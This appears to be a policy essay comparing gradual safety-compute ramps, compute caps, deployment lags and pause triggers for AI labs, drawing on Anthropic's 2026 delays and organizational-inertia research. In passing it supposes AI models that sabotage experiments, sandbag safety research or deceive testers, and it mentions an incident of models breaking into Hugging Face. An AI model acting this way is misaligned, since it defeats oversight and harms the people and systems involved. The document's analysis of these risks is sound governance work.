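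This is reassuring for a regulator who does not know how much protection safety compute will provide. But in Gan's model it always provides some, so the model does not cover a lab that has run out of useful ideas.

Gan's results also raise the question of whether safety effort should rise or fall over time. The model covers the period between the automation of coding and AI that outperforms top experts at everything. In most versions, safety research should get more compute early in this period and less later, relative to what customers get, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. The exception is when safety research becomes much more productive as AI models improve. Cotra's argument depends on something like that exception, since she expects AI to do much of the work. The AI Futures Project also puts more value on time late in the process, when smarter AI can help and the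 risks of haste are greater.

A lab that raised its safety share to the planned maximum before AI automated coding would satisfy both views, because it would enter the dangerous period with a high share and could decide then whether to keep it. If the share were still near its starting level by then, the lab would fail Gan's standard and face the large final jump that worried Cotra. This favors a fast increase over a slow one for a lab already close to automated coding.

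### No point at which the lab must stop

A ramp can also be too permissive. Suppose a lab meets its promised safety share of 20% this year, and its newest model then tries to sabotage an experiment. The ramp doesn't require the lab to withdraw the model. The AI Futures Project similarly argues, about limits on compute, that slowing down would probably help if models were clearly misbehaving, but that the lab should take the misaligned model out of use until it has good protections.

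Cotra's plan has the same gap. If AI systems helped with capabilities research but refused to help with safety research or deliberately did it badly, putting more AI labor into safety would accomplish little. She hoped that labs would then have to disclose the failure and that public alarm would lead to a slowdown, but the decision to slow down would come from outside the ramp.

A lab can raise its safety effort gradually and also commit to triggers. Bengio and colleagues asked for both in one paper. They wanted a third of budgets to go to safety, and they wanted companies to promise specific measures if their models showed specific dangerous capabilities. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt development. The gradual increase would fund the research needed to develop safeguards, and the triggers would set the point at which a lab must have those safeguards to continue.

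Some critics thought even this would come too late. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the AI Futures Project on December 1, Lifland (2026) called the labs' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous." Lifland doubted that researchers were only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Development should resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China. Cotra also wanted to spread the dangerous year over a decade or more but, unlike Lifland, would wait for a clear warning before slowing down.

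## The case for limits that apply now

Triggers and ramps both postpone most of the restraint. Some researchers doubt that a company under competitive pressure will keep either promise. They want labs to accept a limit that applies today and does not depend on anyone judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

Westover (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project on November 30. Westover argues that the wrong way to slow AI down now is through safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a given model is safe enough to use in a given way. Under such a system, a company has to present a safety case before it deploys a model. If outside auditors find the case unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover objects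 to this system even though it is stricter than most existing frameworks, in which the company judges itself.

### Braking near the cliff

Westover compares safety cases to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is can still go over it if the brakes work more slowly than expected.

Karnofsky's safety margin shows how far behind such a mistake could leave a lab. In the earlier example, a lab whose models gained 3 points a month had to start building safeguards at a score of 74 to be ready by 100. If its pace doubled to 6 points a month, much as METR found Anthropic's had over the past year, it would have to start at 53. If it still waited until 74, its models could reach 121 before the safeguards were ready.

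A lab can widen its margin to allow for this, but with a wide enough margin, its models may have passed the starting score some time ago. Westover similarly thinks that recent events already show development at full speed is unsafe. He points to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to security failures at AI companies.

Westover also argues that it would not be enough for a regulator to know with certainty whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. A lab close to building a dangerous model would still have algorithms and data worth stealing, and a thief could use them to build and deploy the model elsewhere. The lab could be at fault even if it deployed nothing. Westover concedes that weak security does not by itself prove that labs should stop now, since they might do better to continue until AI can help secure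 their systems and then pause.

Threshold-triggered commitments would give companies a reason to learn less about the dangers of their models. If a finding of danger can halt development, a company may release fewer models and avoid tests in which they might misbehave, such as tests of hacking ability. The public would then know less about what AI can do.

### When nobody knows how to prove safety

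Westover's most serious objection is that auditors would have to rely on their own judgment while companies pressed them to let development continue. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors to approve dangerous models, letting companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval." Without a written standard, auditors might also favor one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

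Westover admits that the system could fail in the opposite direction and pause AI for too long, which would delay the technology's benefits and might let an adversary build powerful AI first. He treats this as a lesser problem, but it has the same cause as the main one. If nobody can write a convincing safety case, the length of the pause would depend more on the auditor than on the model, because a strict auditor will reject every capable model until the science improves and a compliant one will approve them all.

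A flat limit avoids this problem, but it can last too long. A cap on research holds back a lab with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one, and the cap itself includes no condition for lifting it. In August, the AI Futures Project set out four ways to slow American AI development. It acknowledged the advantage of judging risk directly and considered a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors, to be the ideal. For example, the government might forbid any company to create more than a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. But the group warned that this system would need more preparation than the others and would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

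Westover's article is compatible with that ranking. He wants to develop a science of risk assessment but does not want to wait for it before slowing down.

### Why rivals doubt a promise to stop later

A company that says "we will stop in the future once the situation is dangerous" gives up nothing today, so its rivals have little reason to believe it. Westover argues that slowing down now shows a company is serious because it requires a real sacrifice. A pause with no set date could also surprise other governments and leave them too little time to negotiate.

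Dario Amodei made a promise of this kind on the day Westover's article appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." A rival cannot tell what evidence would change his mind, or how quickly Anthropic would act on it.

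A company that plans to stop late also needs a large enough lead for stopping to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) inferred from Anthropic's behavior that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month.

A company can also abandon a limit that applies now, so rivals still need some trust in it. But they can check each month whether the company is complying, whereas with a trigger they have nothing to observe until a model reaches the threshold. I think even someone who trusts safety cases more than Westover does should take this benefit seriously.

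As a stopgap, Westover wants American regulation that takes effect immediately. It could bar labs from using any model less than six months old, or any model made after January 2026, for AI research. It could also cap compute for AI research at zero, or at 10% of a company's total compute spending at the end of 2026. He thinks the United States can tolerate the delay because it leads China by several months, and because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

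### How a compute cap works

Leicht complained in November that nobody knew what slowing AI would mean in practice. The two most developed answers are a cap on the compute used for capabilities research and a waiting period before labs may use new models to help build their successors.

Under Larsen and Dean's proposed cap, a lab would log every job that runs on its chips, label it as capabilities work or something else, and add up the chip-hours. Capabilities work would include experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training more capable models, and running the AI agents that help with any of these. Projects that made models both safer and more capable would count toward the cap, as would customer conversations that the lab used for training. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities work including these conversations uses 66% of compute before the change and 20% after it.

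The cap slows progress because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model of this relationship, in which L is research labor, R is research compute, and

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45.

If a lab cut R from 66% of its compute to 20% and L stayed the same, software progress would slow to about 58% of its former speed. In practice L would fall too, because AI systems doing research also run on the capped compute.

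METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli used the model to reinterpret this finding, arguing that Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute, and that AI's share falls below half once the extra compute is counted. If he is right, restricting compute would address more of the cause. If METR's figure is closer to the truth, the case for restricting which models do the research is stronger.

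A cap also forces a lab to take compute from capabilities research, although the lab may then give most of that compute to customers. A rising safety share may not have this effect. Gan points out that a lab can find the extra compute for safety by serving its customers less, which leaves its capabilities research on schedule.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period restricts the use of new models but doesn't limit compute. In annawang's proposal, described earlier, the wait applies to each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and the lab can keep training the checkpoint in the meantime. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for instance to replace a model that was already causing harm.

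annawang considered blocking further training as well and decided against it. Labs would then have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Improvements to algorithms would also build up during the wait, as they would during a longer pause.

Longer waits, such as the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested, are called deployment lags. Some versions also allow newer models that are no more capable than the old ones. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from helping with AI research, however old the model is. Either rule can apply to a lab's internal use alone or to its customers' use as well. The difference could be important if one lab can buy access to another's newest model.

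| | Slows | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute cap** | Experiments, training runs and AI research agents | Which models do the research, and whether a lab releases a dangerous model |
| **Waiting period** | The newest model's contribution to research | Total research compute, and work by people and older models |
| **Freeze** | All research by models above a set capability | Training of more capable models, and work by people and weaker models |

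A simple equation shows when a wait has the most effect. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the capability c of the model doing it. Without a wait, dc/dt = k·c(t). With a wait of w days, the researchers use an older model, so dc/dt = k·c(t − w). Capability then grows at a steady rate λ that satisfies

λ = k·e^(−λw).

A 14-day wait would stretch a capability doubling time of 182 days to about 192 days, and a doubling time of 7 days to 14 days. A short wait therefore does little at today's pace but would matter much more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. The example overstates the effect as long as people still do some of the research.

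Both measures require auditors who can see all of a lab's compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a lab could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

### A cap can be abrupt too

In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab cuts capabilities research from about two-thirds of its compute to a fifth. If it did so in one step, it would have to find new uses for 46% of its compute at once, while the trigger lab in the first example had to move only 25% of its resources. The proposed cap of 15% would require an even larger shift. A limit that applies now removes the need to trust a promise about the future, but a company may find the change just as hard to make.

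A lab could phase the cap in as it acquires new chips, without taking any existing compute away from capabilities research. Suppose, for illustration, that the lab's compute doubles every six months. If it kept capabilities research at its present amount of compute and put all new compute into other work, capabilities research would fall to 33% of the total after six months and 20% after about ten.

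Phasing in the cap reduces the slowdown. Over those ten months, a lab that went straight to 20% would use about 70% less compute for capabilities research than it would with no cap, while a lab that phased in the cap would use about 50% less. By the end, both versions would allow the same amount, a fifth of the lab's larger total, which would equal two-thirds of its original total.

This also means that a percentage cap becomes looser as a lab grows. Westover's alternative would stay fixed at an amount equal to 10% of spending at the end of 2026. If spending also doubled every six months, that amount would be 2.5% of the total a year later.

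Regulators could also adjust a cap as they learned more. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise at a variable rate, or taxes that regulators can change. Nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable, and a complete pause that came too early would stop AI progress when safety work achieved relatively little. This reasoning is close to Karnofsky's view in 2023, but it supports an adjustable limit at least as well as a trigger.

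### Hubinger's alternative

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for blocking the internal deployment of new models rather than moving compute away from capabilities research. He discussed this mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. Such a system can target the models that assessors consider dangerous, while a cap slows all capabilities research.

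On November 24, two members of the AI Futures Project replied with *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), which compares caps with lags and freezes as separate policies, without any risk assessment. They found caps about as good or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. Political difficulties aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag or freeze has more benefit over the long term. If either were much easier to introduce, they would support that one.

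The two sides are therefore fairly close on which measure to use, but they differ more on whether it should depend on an assessment. A 90-day block on every new model is a standing limit. If the block instead lasts until assessors are satisfied, it is a trigger, and Westover's objections to safety cases apply fully.

A regulator could combine these rules by requiring every model to wait at least 90 days, and then pass a safety case, before it could help build its successor. The 90-day minimum would apply even if the auditors approved every safety case. A strict auditor could still extend the wait indefinitely, so the combination addresses the main problem Westover raised but not the one he conceded.

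### Anthropic's two steps in November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic adopted its own waiting period and announced that it had postponed its next major training run. The Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) confirms both steps.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and said the period might grow. He would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that even a short delay prevents "the tightest version" of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts work on the next. The delay also gives people more time to study the model.

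Anthropic's rule is narrower than annawang's proposal, which would block all internal use except safety testing. Anthropic's staff can use a new model for other work from the first day. The rule still requires some judgment about which models advance the frontier and which projects aim to improve capabilities, but it applies whether or not anyone has found the model dangerous.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argued that the wait was far too short. He supposed that Anthropic might lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, even if no progress happened during them. That would increase the total time by less than 8% if each generation took six months, but would double it if each took two weeks. His larger objection is that Anthropic could choose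 to stop altogether, and that it will not adopt even the 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do too.

Anthropic's second step was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

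Anthropic used the delay to move more than 100 employees from other areas into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. It also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Westover said a system focused on deployment would neglect security gains of this kind.

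But other capabilities research continued, so Lifland expected the six-week delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The delay also has no fixed end. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, so Anthropic decides when to resume.

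## Can firms change course abruptly?

Anthropic's delay showed that a lab can move some of its staff to safety work at short notice. Cotra's case for gradual increases rests on a broader claim, that large companies struggle to change direction suddenly. If so, a lab that has promised to move 30% of its compute to safety work when a model crosses a threshold may fail to do so even if its leaders want to comply. Otherwise, gradual increases lose much of their advantage over threshold-triggered commitments.

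Management researchers disagree about this too. O'Reilly and Tushman describe one camp that thinks established organizations can adapt, and another that thinks they mostly can't and that industries change because new organizations replace old ones. Some researchers in the first camp think firms adapt in rare, sudden bursts rather than smoothly.

### Why reliable organizations resist change

*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, argues that the qualities that help organizations survive also make them resist change. Customers, investors and staff favor organizations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their decisions. To do both, an organization has to repeat the same procedures and keep the same people in charge of the same things. Organizations that do this well tend to outlast the others, so the survivors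 are hard to change however good their managers are.

Hannan and Freeman did not test this theoretical argument on a sample of firms, but it explains what organizational inertia would mean for a lab. They considered an organization inert if it reorganizes more slowly than its conditions change. A lab could be very quick by ordinary standards and still be inert if AI systems were improving dramatically every few months.

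Hannan and Freeman also expected some parts of an organization to resist change more than others. The most resistant parts make up its core: its stated goals, authority structure, main technology and marketing strategy. A lab can hire more safety researchers without changing any of these. But giving those researchers the power to block a profitable release changes the authority structure, so the theory predicts much more resistance.

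Slow change also has dangers. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, derived a theorem that an organization's risk of failure rises with the time it spends reorganizing. The theorem depends on their assumptions, so it is not evidence about real firms, but it points to a risk that the case for gradual commitments leaves out. A lab that reshuffled its teams every year for five years would be reorganizing the whole time. It could avoid most of this risk by adding people to existing safety teams instead.

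### Polaroid met its target and still failed

Polaroid is a standard example of a company that could not adapt. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) is an in-depth case study of its response to digital photography, and *Polaroid* (Davies, 2009) summarizes the figures from that case for a course at MIT. The figures show that the company did not ignore the new technology. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by 1989 digital imaging received more than 40% of its research and development spending.

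Polaroid's researchers made major technical breakthroughs, but few successful products followed. The company did not release its PDC-2000 digital camera until 1996, priced at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 more than 90% of its revenue still came from established products, and digital imaging had lost $120–130 million.

Tripsas and Gavetti traced Polaroid's failure largely to its managers' beliefs about the business. Polaroid had always made its money on film, as a razor company does on blades, and a digital camera needs no film. Managers also believed that great technology created its own market, so they saw little need for conventional market research.

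Polaroid did move resources, so its case is poor evidence that companies can't. Eight years after setting up its digital group, it was giving digital imaging a larger share of its research budget than the one third that Bengio and colleagues want for AI safety, so it had in effect completed a gradual increase. A lab could likewise reach its promised safety share while its leaders still valued safety projects mainly for how much they helped the next product. Polaroid is only one company, and researchers study it because it failed, so the case can't show how common such failures are.

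### Money moves faster than routines

Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard, offered a more general explanation in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), which distinguishes two ways a firm can fail to respond when its industry changes. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a research digest from the European business school ESCP, defines the first, resource rigidity, as a failure to change what the firm invests in, and the second, routine rigidity, as a failure to change the processes that use those investments.

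Gilbert studied how eight newspapers responded to the internet. When managers saw the internet as a threat to the printed paper, they found money for online projects. But the same sense of threat led them to centralize authority, experiment less and rely on what they already knew. They spent heavily on websites that largely reproduced the newspaper.

A later case study, *Change in the presence of residual fit* (Gilbert, 2006), followed one newspaper organization over time. It found that managers typically did not respond to an opportunity until they also saw it as a threat, and that the threat could then make the organization more rigid. Setting up a separate unit solved this problem because its staff could treat the internet as an opportunity while senior managers, alarmed about the main business, kept funding the unit.

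Both studies are small and cover one industry. ESCP describes the 2005 work as influential but limited, and its digest presents a study that set out to replicate it and extend it to other settings. Still, the distinction is useful for AI labs because it divides Cotra's claim into two parts, which may not be equally true. Applied to a lab whose model has just crossed a threshold, it would look roughly like this:

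| | What leaders can order within days or weeks | What takes practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Give safety teams more chips | Designing experiments that make good use of them |
| **Staff** | Transfer engineers to safety teams | Training them and judging their results |
| **AI labor** | Assign more AI agents to safety research | Knowing which of their findings to trust |
| **Authority** | Announce that safety staff can stop a release | Getting managers to accept a stop that costs the company money |

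A failed safety test or a serious incident is the sort of threat that prompts firms to commit more money. The newspapers' response to threat suggests that the lab would then spend it on familiar work. That would be fine for some safeguards, such as the security fixes Anthropic made during its delay, because experienced engineers already know how to do much of the work. But nobody has a reliable procedure for alignment research. It depends on trying many approaches, and Gilbert found that managers under threat allowed less experimentation.

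Labs should build their safety routines before they reach the threshold, even if most of the money comes later. A small safety division with its own methods and real authority could absorb a sudden increase in funding better than a larger one that had spent years producing reports nobody used. An outsider who knew only what share of its budget a lab spent on safety could not tell which kind of division it had.

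Firms can also do some preparation without a ramp. In an online discussion about pauses at AI labs, one participant suggested giving every employee a "pause role," a safety project or team to join if the company stopped capabilities work. But the same person added that which work was useful would depend on what had caused the pause. Engineers assigned to prevent the theft of model weights would not be much help if the problem was a model that deceived its testers.

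Another participant thought firms could change course abruptly more easily than most people expect. Software companies often reorganize, sometimes moving large groups between very different teams. People who run servers or clean data can do much the same work for any project, so only a fairly small number of researchers would have to change what they do. The point about resources is sensible, but those researchers are also the people whose routines matter most.

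### When change comes in bursts

The study most at odds with a gradual ramp is *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (1994), by Elaine Romanelli and Michael Tushman. They tested the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, summarize as long periods of small changes with brief periods of radical change between them. Romanelli and Tushman examined the histories of 25 American minicomputer makers that started in the late 1960s, looking for fundamental changes in strategy, structure and the distribution of power.

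A large majority of these transformations happened quickly and affected most or all parts of the company at once. Small changes did not add up to a transformation. Companies were more likely to transform after a major change in their surroundings or the arrival of a new chief executive.

If labs behave the same way, a promise to raise the share of effort devoted to safety by a few percentage points a year may never change the company's purpose. The share would rise, but the people who decide when to release a model might keep the same priorities and power. Supporters of triggers could argue that a threshold provides the shock that makes a real transformation possible.

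The minicomputer study is weaker evidence for triggers than it first appears, partly because Romanelli and Tushman classed a transformation as abrupt if the changes fell within two years. A minicomputer maker that took 20 months would meet that definition, but a lab that took as long would miss Cotra's 12-month window. The finding also concerns firms that did change, so it does not show that a firm can change whenever it needs to.

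*Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (Wischnevsky and Damanpour, 2005) repeated the test in a calmer industry, following 50 American bank holding companies from 1975 to 1995. Both sudden and gradual transformations were common. Gradual change can therefore reach an organization's core, at least in banking. The banks that transformed themselves suddenly did not perform significantly better or worse afterward.

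They also found that a new chief executive from outside the company or a major shift in regulation made a sudden transformation more likely. But banks whose performance had fallen sharply were less likely to transform at all. A crisis can therefore make a company less able to change, which fits Gilbert's account of routines. A lab that waits for a serious incident before reorganizing may then be less able to do it.

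Brown and Eisenhardt questioned whether firms in fast-moving industries normally change in bursts. They compared more and less successful computer firms and found that the successful ones changed continuously, moving from one project to the next at regular intervals instead of waiting for an event to force them. Many also ran cheap experiments to learn about possible futures.

This supports tying at least part of a ramp to the calendar. A lab that reviews its safety share every three months gets regular practice at moving people and compute, and no one has to agree that anything is wrong before the next move. But the computer firms changed their products to sell more of them, so their success doesn't show that a company will keep to a schedule that reduces its sales.

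### Agreeing in advance to save more

The best-known evidence for scheduled increases comes from pensions. In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested a plan in which workers agree now to save part of each future pay rise. People find it easier to accept a sacrifice later than today. They also dislike seeing their take-home pay fall, and the plan avoids this by increasing savings only when pay rises. Once workers have joined, inertia helps raise their savings, because the increases happen even if they do nothing.

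In the first trial, at a midsize manufacturing company, an adviser met 286 employees and suggested that they increase their savings immediately, in most cases by five percentage points of pay. Only 79 agreed. The adviser offered the other 207 the gradual plan, which would raise their savings by three points at each pay rise, and 162 of them (78%) joined. Four-fifths of those who joined were still in the plan at the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months.

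The employees who raised their savings rate all at once went from 4.4% to about 9% and stayed there. Those who had refused an immediate increase ended up saving considerably more. The employees chose their own plans, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the result is what a supporter of gradual increases would hope to see.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues studied nine American workplace pension plans, including some that raised employees' savings automatically unless they opted out. Only 40% of the employees with this default accepted the first increase on the date it was due, and more opted out later. Many withdrew their savings when they changed jobs. Allowing for this, automatic increases raised the long-run saving rate by only 0.3% of income. Automatic enrollment, which signs employees up to save,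 added 0.6%.

The two studies are compatible because they cover different groups. Thaler and Benartzi's savers had talked to an adviser and chosen to join, while the people in the later study were enrolled by their employers. A lab that adopts a ramp because its rivals or critics expect one may have more in common with the second group. And if 60% of workers didn't make the first small increase on time, a published schedule is weak evidence that a lab will follow it.

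A lab can copy the most attractive feature of the savings plan by taking safety's increases out of growth. If total compute grows by a factor G and all other work keeps the amount it already has, safety's share can rise from s₀ to

s₁ = 1 − (1 − s₀)/G.

A lab that devotes 5% of its compute to safety could raise that share to 52.5% by doubling its total compute and giving all the new chips to safety, without taking any from other teams. Reaching 30% this way would require only 36% growth, which would take less than three months if compute doubled every six months.

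But companies judge losses differently from workers. A worker who saves more out of each raise sees no cut when comparing this month's pay with last month's. A lab compares its capabilities research with that of its rivals, so holding compute steady while a competitor doubles its own feels like falling behind. Rivals can also gain a great deal when a lab slows down, whereas other employees gain nothing when a worker saves more. Teams within a company also want different things, and those that lose out as safety commitments gradually increase can reopen the argument at every budget meeting.

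The savings plan also works because the employer's payroll department makes each increase, and the worker has to act to stop it. At a lab, the executives who might want to skip an increase are usually the people who would have to approve it. A lab could copy the plan more closely by having the software that allocates its chips raise the share for safety every quarter unless the board voted, on the record, to cancel the increase.

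### Staff may leave a paused lab

If a lab orders its researchers to stop capabilities work, they may quit. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, the online post behind the discussion of pause roles, describes this problem, although its writer admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how labs are run.

A pause would most affect the people who train frontier models. They tend to have high status and long records at the company, so they could rally their colleagues against it. The writer thought an overnight restructuring might provoke a revolt as large as the one at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board fired Sam Altman, employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and he soon returned as CEO.

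Employees who left during a pause could take their skills and inside knowledge to labs that were still training. The pause might then slow the most careful lab, speed up the others, and bring more companies close to dangerous capabilities. Leaders who expected this would have a strong reason never to declare that their model had crossed the threshold.

Pay makes an abrupt change even harder. One commenter pointed out that labs pay employees partly in a share of future profits, which would lose much of its value if capabilities work stopped. A lab could pay more in cash or buy shares back from its staff, but firms struggle to change their incentives when conditions change. Kaplan and Henderson (2005), in *Inertia and Incentives*, noted that economists could not explain why, and argued that incentives are closely linked to what employees understand about the organization. A researcher who has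 spent five years watching the company promote people for better models may not believe a sudden announcement that safety work now counts as much.

The post's other remedies mostly involve preparing earlier. A lab could run internal prediction markets on the chance of a pause and warn staff if one looked likely within a year. It could keep an up-to-date restructuring plan so that fewer people were left without a role, and offer unhappy researchers paid leave, perhaps for several years. Labs could also agree with each other on when to pause, which would give departing staff fewer places to go.

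Paid leave would be the least reliable of these. Another commenter argued that few people had the skills to build frontier models mainly because few had had access to enough chips. If a lab paid its experts to stay home, others would learn, and AI might eventually replace the missing talent. The lab would also be spending heavily while it lost its lead.

A gradual ramp makes a mass departure less likely because there is no single day on which hundreds of people lose their projects. A lab can also raise the share of its researchers who work on safety through hiring. If it has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them in safety, and hires another 1,000, it can reach 30% by putting 550 of the new people into safety, without reassigning anyone. Some capabilities researchers might still leave for a company with fewer restrictions, but they would probably go a few at a time.

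No one has measured how many people would leave in either case. The support for *Pacing the Frontier* among lab employees suggests that many would accept a slower pace, or even welcome it. But a rival might benefit from hiring even a few dozen people who knew how a paused lab's best model worked.

### What carries over to AI labs

Most of this research suggests that labs should find abrupt change easier than the average large company does. Inertia tends to grow with age, and in patent records older firms move more slowly into new areas of technology. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Both are younger than the banks in Wischnevsky and Damanpour's study were, and much more like the minicomputer makers, which were new companies in a new industry. Google DeepMind belongs to an older and far larger corporation, so Cotra's concern probably applies more strongly to it.

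Rapid growth also helps labs change course, because they can assign new chips and new hires to a new priority while existing teams carry on. Founders who still run their companies can impose a change that a hired manager would have to negotiate. OpenAI's rapid reallocation in 2026 also counts against the strongest version of Cotra's claim.

But the same founders can make change harder. In both the minicomputer and banking studies, transformation was associated with a change of chief executive, and a founder with firm control is hard to replace. If the founder's basic beliefs about the business are wrong, as those of Polaroid's managers were, a young company can have as much trouble changing as an old one.

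None of these studies could anticipate the growth of AI labor, which should make it easier to move labor to safety as AI agents take over more of the research. Agents have no shares, careers or professional status to protect, and a lab can give thousands of them a new assignment in an afternoon. The people who check the agents' work will still need methods and experience, so routines are likely to be the bottleneck.

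These firms differ most from AI labs in their motive for changing. Polaroid, the newspapers, the minicomputer makers and the banks were all trying to survive or make money, and some of them still failed to change in time. A lab that shifted suddenly to safety would lose money and perhaps its lead. We can learn something from the research about how fast a lab could make that shift, but very little about whether its leaders would choose to.

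## What happened to Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's record is better evidence of what a lab's leaders will choose. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained a pause clause from September 2023 to February 2026, and the company has published every version, usually with its reasons for the changes. Anthropic never paused under the clause. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that a new model had reached a threshold. Nine months later it removed the clause, before a more demanding threshold could require a pause.

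### The original promise

Version 1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic had at the time, and ASL-3 covered models dangerous enough to need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) still describes the original document as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

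Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. This was useful because a company that writes its rules a level ahead has less chance to fit them to a product it is about to release.

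The policy had one narrow exception. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

Anthropic also had to test its models at least every three months. As a safety margin, the tests had to give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Effective compute combines training compute with gains from better algorithms.

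A year later, Anthropic admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best answers from a model. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had created more than a minimal risk.

### Looser rules before the first threshold

In October 2024, version 2.0 relaxed the rules that Anthropic had found hard to follow. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how quickly models would improve. Anthropic argued that the three-month schedule led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate a precise margin.

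Both arguments are reasonable, but a lab that tests less often needs a larger margin. In the earlier example based on Karnofsky's buffer, a lab that tested every three months had to act at a score of 86, while one that tested every six months would have to act at 77. Anthropic limited the problem by keeping a separate rule that required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold.

One change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on tests it had specified in advance. This meant that a lack of evidence no longer counted in the company's favor.

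Other changes weakened the policy. Under version 1, a model that could copy itself and operate on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would instead evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster. Anthropic also broadened the emergency exception, which made the pause clause depend partly on what rivals did. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, it promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

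In March 2025, version 2.1 ended the promise to define each level in advance. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, it activated ASL-3 while ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

### How Anthropic activated the third level

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were safely below the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers screened users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked dangerous content. Trusted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards.

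Anthropic had published its plans for these measures seven months earlier. The security plans included requiring several people to approve access to model weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. This early planning supports Painter's claim that a trigger can make a company prepare well before it reaches the threshold. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had led it to build better classifiers and that it had introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost.

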